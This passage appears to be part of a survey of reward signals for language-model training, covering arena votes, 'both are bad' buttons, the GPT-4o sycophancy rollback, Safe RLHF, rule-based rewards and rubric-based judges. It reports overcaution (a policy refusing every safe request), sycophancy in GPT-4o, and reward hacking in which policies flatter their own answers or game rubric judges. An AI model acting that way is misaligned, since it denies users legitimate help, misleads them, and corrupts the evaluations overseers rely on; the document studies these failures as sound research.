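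### Votes between similar models

Arena votes show more directly what happens when two answers have much in common. *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, by Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), compares votes on matchups between related chatbots with what their results against other chatbots would predict. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, although their records against the same opponents implied 60.3%.

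To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number k, which is 1 for unrelated models. In 1.8 million votes, k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% chance of winning into 76%. In newer data that included the answers' text, similar wording predicted a larger k better than similar meaning did.

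Cancellation would produce this pattern, because people would decide based on the few remaining differences. But related models also tend to do well or badly on the same prompts, which could produce the pattern without any change in how people weigh qualities. The result counts against limited attention as the whole explanation. In Xing's model, people are less decisive when answers are hard to tell apart, but votes between closely related models were more decisive.

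If the same happens in training data, a reward model could overestimate the gap between two answers sampled from the same policy. Bakshi and colleagues found a k of 1.17 for such pairs in Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, but the effect wasn't clear in the training portion alone.

### The "both are bad" button

Chatbot Arena's fourth button, "both are bad", lets visitors reject both answers, which a forced choice doesn't allow. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that visitors chose "both are bad" in 17.0% of about 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, and "tie" in 18.7%. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) reports 11,594 "both are bad" votes among 100,822 in another Arena log, or 11.5%, and excludes them from its main experiments.

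When rankings keep these votes, they often treat them as ordinary ties. Elo code quoted in the forum thread *Human level representation?* gives each model half a win in both cases. Chen and colleagues did the same when they estimated the models' strength. Scale AI does too, even though its voters can choose between "both good" and "both bad".

Counting a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each chatbot lowers the stronger one's score and raises the weaker one's. Suppose chatbot A is 1 point ahead of B, so A should win 73% of the time. A win for A widens the gap in proportion to 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, while a "both are bad" vote narrows it almost as much, in proportion to 0.73 − 0.50 = 0.23. If both chatbots had recommended mixing bleach with vinegar, a voter who noticed could choose "both are bad", but the ranking would record only that the two were closer in quality.

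Leaving out draws may improve rankings, but it still discards the warning that both answers were bad. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that ignoring draws when updating chatbots' scores improved predictions of later votes by 1–3%, even though those votes included draws. Draws were more common on very easy prompts and on prompts with an objective answer, but chatbots with similar scores were hardly more likely to draw. Tang and colleagues didn't separate "both are bad" votes from other draws, so their results combine draws between two correct answers to an easy question with draws between two failures on a hard one.

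Even if a site reported "both are bad" votes separately, their meaning could change over time. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed and found that the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among the same voters, so a change in who visited the site can't fully explain the increase. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. People seem to have become harder to satisfy without changing which answers they preferred, probably because they had got used to better models.

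An absolute label from 2023 may reflect a lower standard than the same label from 2024, which is a point in favour of comparisons. Chen and colleagues could remove most of this drift in standards by measuring it on other unchanged models and subtracting it. They also suggest asking for both a forced choice and a separate judgement of whether the answers are acceptable, much like two-question surveys in marketing.

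The "both are bad" button also doesn't record what was wrong with the answers. Refusals account for only a small part of its use. When Chen and colleagues left out conversations with a flagged refusal, its share of votes fell only from 17.1% to 16.6%. The remaining votes could reflect false, dangerous or merely dull answers, and voters wouldn't press the button over a danger in both answers that they hadn't noticed.

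### Thumbs-up feedback and the GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users or agreed with them to please them. It also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

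In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which had pushed the model towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fuller account of 2 May, explains that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

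Suppose, for example, that the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point lower than a plain one, while the thumbs signal scores it 3 points higher. If the thumbs signal is added to the primary signal with a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer is 0.4 points behind. At a weight of 0.5, it is 0.5 points ahead, and training will encourage flattery even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

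OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI says such tests draw on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, but it didn't publish separate results for each. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for it. The company went ahead because users had responded well, and it later called that decision wrong.

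The episode is good evidence that flattery can distort a reward signal even when users see only one answer. A user with no other answer to compare may click thumbs-up just because they enjoy being praised. Li and Hsee's experiments imply that flattery may even influence single judgements more than comparisons.

The OpenAI episode is much weaker evidence about which format is worse. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It didn't say whether the primary signal came from comparisons, so we can't conclude from the episode that comparisons had been limiting flattery. The users who clicked were also rating answers that flattered them, whereas a paid labeller usually judges answers written for someone else. A fair test would show the same flattering and plain answers to some users one at a time and to others in pairs.

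After the rollback, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also planned to take expert testers' impressions more seriously and to let some users opt in to a trial before release. Neither account proposed replacing thumbs ratings with side-by-side comparisons.

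## Safety labels and written rubrics as a remedy

Developers can judge each answer against a standard they wrote beforehand, such as a definition of harm or a list of criteria. These judgments can record that two answers are both dangerous, which a choice between them can't. But a written standard covers only the qualities its writers included. In several recent methods, the criteria come from comparing pairs of answers, so they can also omit a flaw that both answers share.

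### Marking both answers unsafe

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then ranked two answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Because they labelled answers before comparing them, the reverse of the order in marketing's two-question surveys, a bad answer was less likely to look acceptable beside a worse one.

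The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The judgements about harm trained a separate cost model, which should give more harmful answers a higher score C. If y_h is the more harmful answer in a pair and y_l the less harmful one, the loss is

loss = −log σ( C(x, y_h) − C(x, y_l) ) − log σ( s_h C(x, y_h) ) − log σ( s_l C(x, y_l) ),

where s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two compare each answer with an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe, whose cost is zero.

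Suppose crowdworkers label mould answers A and B unsafe and rank B as more harmful, because it tells the user to leave the mixture on for ten minutes. Here are two sets of costs that the model might give them:

| Cost of A | Cost of B | Loss from the comparison | Loss from the labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 0.31 | 3.44 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.75 |

The comparison fits both rows equally well, but the labels fit the second row much better, where both answers are on the unsafe side of zero. Like the second question in marketing surveys, the labels also let training change the weight on a danger that both answers share, as long as the data include some safe answers.

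*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the comparison term forces the cost model to give one of two harmless answers a higher cost. This is true, but costs of −2 and −1 would satisfy the comparison and still mark both answers safe. The paper also shows a safe answer that the cost model scored at 0.80, on the unsafe side of zero. Some errors like this are expected, since Dai and colleagues report that their final cost model put about 86% of test answers on the correct side.

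The critics propose training on safety labels alone. Dai and colleagues had tried something similar, using a safety classifier's output as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. A plausible reason is that labels don't distinguish between unsafe answers, while comparisons also show which of two unsafe answers is less bad.

Three rounds of training cut the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45%. Researchers also added prompts that had defeated earlier versions, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone. In a more direct test, crowdworkers gave one overall preference instead of judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The resulting policy became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. That test removed both the safety labels and the separate rankings, so their effects can't be distinguished.

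The zero point also lets developers set a limit on harm. Dai and colleagues trained the policy to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average cost below a threshold. But an average can hide a dangerous answer. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 have an average cost of −0.1. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this weakness "safety compensation".

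### A model that refused everything

OpenAI researchers encountered the gap in comparison data while building a baseline for *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Experienced annotators rated four answers to each safety-related prompt, and the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons. The first policy they trained this way refused every safe request in their evaluation.

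Only a third of the safe prompts came with a low-ranked refusal, so the training data contained too little evidence that refusing a safe request was wrong. The reward model gave needless refusals almost the same score as helpful answers, even though the annotators hadn't preferred the refusals. The safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but that was enough to damage the policy. The researchers fixed the data by adding a low-ranked refusal to every safe prompt.

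This is a rare real example of the second possible fault, in which the judges choose correctly but the pairs don't differ in the way that matters. It also shows that better-chosen pairs can help even if the format stays the same.

Rule-based rewards were the researchers' alternative. A language model estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements is true of an answer, such as that it refuses or that it judges the user. The total reward is

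R_total = R_helpful + Σ_i w_i φ_i,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness, φ_i is the value of feature i (mostly these probabilities) and w_i is its weight. The weights also come from rankings, but the researchers generated the answers to order. For a request that the model should refuse, they produced a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with forbidden content. The qualities they cared about therefore differed within every set.

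People who didn't know which model had written each answer then judged the results:

| Training | Free of unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With repaired human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is a kind of average that drops sharply if either percentage is low. The rules produced the best balance, but the human data produced the safest model. A developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than several needless refusals might still choose the human data.

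### How *Rubrics as Rewards* scores an answer

OpenAI wrote its rules for broad types of request. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. The model used the question and a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria, each of which had to make sense on its own. It sorted them into four categories, which the researchers weighted: essential (1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) and pitfall (0.9).

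An AI judge scores answers against the rubric in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

One published example asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severely acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the problem too fast is dangerous. Here is that rubric, without its pitfall, applied to two invented answers. The first works out the formula and recommends the full 780, and the second just says to give 150:

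| Criterion | Weight | Detailed answer, 780 mEq | Short answer, 150 mEq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | no | yes |
| Explains why to correct only partly at first | 0.7 | no | no |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts the dose | 0.7 | no | no |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood results | 0.7 | yes | no |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | no | no |
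| Reward | | 39% | 23% |

If two answers both recommended 780, the rubric would record the mistake in each. But the explicit reward is still higher for the detailed answer with the wrong dose than for the short one with the right dose. Under the instructions for writing medical rubrics, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but in a weighted sum, other criteria can make up for the miss.

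The wording of a criterion can also reverse its meaning. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so that meeting them earns points. But the pitfall in this example begins "Does not mention the risks" of correcting too fast, so a positive weight would reward an answer for leaving out the warning.

### Results against ratings

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with an AI judge's overall ratings from 1 to 10. The table gives results for policies trained on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, and tested on 1,000 others:

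| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

All the rubric rewards here use the implicit version. A rubric raised the score by 8.1 points when no reference answer was available and by 4.2 points when one was, so much of the benefit came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. HealthBench also scores answers against rubrics, which probably favours policies trained on rubrics. The relative gain over plain ratings was up to 31% on HealthBench but at most 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

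Removing the category labels, which set the weights, or the pitfalls made little difference. The HealthBench score rose from 37.2% to 38.8% without the labels and stayed at 37.2% without the pitfalls. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model may struggle to predict which mistakes a policy will make. They didn't train a policy with a reward model fitted to preferences, so their results support using rubrics over overall ratings but don't show that rubrics work better than comparisons.

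At a later stage, their training method can also cancel the penalty for a flaw that every answer shares. It samples 16 answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. If all 16 recommend mixing vinegar with bleach, failing the safety criterion lowers every score equally, so the penalty has no effect on the policy.

A rubric helps once a safe answer appears. Suppose 15 answers resemble B and total 3 each, while one safe answer resembles C and totals 6. The safe answer scores above the average of 3.19, so training encourages it. Without the safety criterion, the other answers would still score 3, but the safe answer would score only 1, and training would discourage it.

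### Checklists and preference-trained reward models

Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made the missing comparison between checklists and reward models. A large language model wrote yes-or-no questions for each of 130,000 instructions and gave each question a weight from 0 to 100. An AI judge scored each response 25 times on each question, from 0 to 100, and a program checked anything that code could verify, such as whether a particular word appeared.

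The researchers then turned the scores back into choices. They sampled two answers per prompt, kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and trained a policy with DPO to prefer the answer with the higher total. This removed the checklist's record of when both answers failed a question. The experiment can therefore show whether checklists produce better choices, but not whether absolute scores help in training.

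They trained other policies in the same way with choices from two established reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and from the same AI judge without a checklist. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, later trained the same starting model with their own rubric-based judge. The table combines the results, with figures for the last row from a February 2026 update:

| Source of the choices | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
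|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork | 76.0 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| AI judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| AI judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Rubric-based judge | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |

The first two benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two compare its general answers with another model's. The fairest test of a checklist is to compare the two AI-judge rows, because they use the same judge. The checklist improved all four scores. Compared with Skywork, which learned from preference pairs, the checklist did better at following instructions and worse on general answers. The rubric-based judge beat Skywork on three of the four benchmarks and nearly matched it on the last.

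None of these benchmarks measures honesty or safety. On RewardBench's safety category, the checklist ranked 71.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 93.0% for Skywork and 90.5% for ArmoRM. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that checklists are no substitute for safety training. A checklist written from the user's request mostly tests whether the answer does what the user wanted, so a proper refusal could easily fail it.

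*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports that, on four benchmarks, its rubric-based judge matched human preferences more often than strong conventional reward models did. But that judge compares two answers and adapts its rubric to each pair, so the result is stronger evidence for written criteria than for judging answers one at a time.

### When pairs supply the criteria

Liu and colleagues' rubric-based judge also takes both answers as input, and its rubrics come from comparisons. To make the judge's training data, a language model reads a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and writes criteria that explain the preference. The researchers keep a rubric only if a judge using it picks the preferred answer. *CDRRM* (2026) also builds its rubrics from contrasts between answers.

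A criterion that both answers fail can't explain why one of them won. If asked why B beat A, the language model would probably list soaking time and stopping the mould's return but leave out the vinegar. The filter wouldn't catch the omission, because those two criteria are enough to pick B.

The method reduces the problem in part by adding "hard rules" taken from the prompt to the principles each rubric draws from the contrast between answers. If a user asks for fewer than two paragraphs, that limit belongs in the rubric even when both answers break it. But hard rules rarely require an answer to be true or safe, because few users explicitly ask for that.

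Liu and colleagues also train a separate model to write rubrics from the prompt alone. If the paired responses to some prompts differed in accuracy, this model, like an ordinary reward model, might learn to treat accuracy as a criterion and apply it to other prompts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may inherit biases from the preference data, and they leave absolute scoring as an open problem.

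*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) starts from a rubric written by people and adds to it during training. At each step, a language model compares answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier version and turns new differences into criteria. This can catch bad behavior that the policy has just learned. For example, earlier researchers had seen policies praise their own answers with lines such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often misled the judge.

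A flaw that both answers share is harder to catch. The instructions tell the language model to look for differences and not to add criteria from its own knowledge that aren't based on either answer. If neither answer warned against mixing bleach and vinegar, the model would have little basis for adding that warning to the criteria. The original human rubric is the main protection against such omissions.

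Rezaei and colleagues prove that if the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training step is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria left out. Suppose the mould rubric started with only its first item, "names something that removes mould". The missing items would have weights of 1, 1 and 5. Comparing A with B could add the first two and reduce the missing weight from 7 to 5, but finding the last one would require an answer like C.

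In the experiments, adding criteria drawn from comparisons improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics. This shows that comparisons can usefully extend a rubric, but the experiments didn't test whether the rubric still missed flaws that the compared responses shared.

Rubrics don't have to come from pairs of responses. *Rubricon* (2026) describes other methods, including one that breaks down qualities chosen in advance. Developers could use this method to put honesty and safety on every rubric. Viswanathan and colleagues similarly added one requirement to every checklist after their policies began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer itself. The requirement, which had the maximum weight, was that the answer address the request directly and suit its context. General criteria aren't enough on their own, though. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they used the same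 four criteria for every prompt than when they used tailored rubrics.

### Higher scores and worse answers

Even a rubric that people wrote carefully can fail when a policy trains against it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a medical policy trained with a strong judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared its answers with those of the untrained model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

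The paper attributes the problem to criteria that the rubric left out. A rubric that lists points to cover rewards answers for covering them, but may not penalize false details, irrelevant material or excessive length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same pattern in clinical consultations. Training raised the answers' coverage by 5 points but lowered their appropriateness by 28, to less than half its starting level. When two AI judges compared answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other did so in nearly all pairs.

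These results complicate the case against comparison, because comparing whole answers exposed damage that the written standard had missed. In *JudgmentBench*, too, lawyers recognised the better answer more often when they compared answers than when they filled in a detailed rubric.

Judges also make mistakes in applying a rubric. In OpenAI's experiments, the smallest grader judged 44% of statements correctly, compared with 94% for the largest. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks such mistakes during training by having a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers. One of its measures is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger judge rejects. If this share grows, the policy may be learning to win the training judge's approval without meeting the criteria.

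*Rubric Dropout* randomly omits some criteria at each step, so the list the policy trains against keeps changing. This may discourage the policy from exploiting particular wordings, but it can't add criteria missing from the original rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training.

### Choosing the weights

A complete list still leaves open how much each criterion should count. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that very different answers can get the same total. If safety had a weight of 1 on the mould rubric, an answer that gave a safe way to remove the mould and explained nothing else would tie with a dangerous answer that met one more of the minor criteria.

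One method borrows from exam scoring. It treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence of an answer's overall quality, so a criterion counts for more when it separates good answers from bad ones. Across four test sets, this raised the average score by 1.7 points over a standard training method. But an important criterion may not separate the current answers well. If almost every answer contains the same dangerous advice, the safety criterion separates very few of them, so it counts for little.

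People can also set weights by comparing answers, a method that *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests. The weights must add up to 1, with at least 0.01 for each criterion, and each choice between answers rules out some combinations of weights. Someone who prefers the safe mould answer C to the more detailed B must give safety more weight than soaking time and stopping the mould's return combined. That choice still allows any safety weight from just over 0.02 to 0.97, because the first criterion, which both answers meet, can take up the rest.

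More choices narrow the range of weights that fit a person's preferences, and sometimes they show that no set of weights fits. But a choice between A and B doesn't directly limit the weight for safety, so someone has to set that weight deliberately or include pairs with a safe answer.
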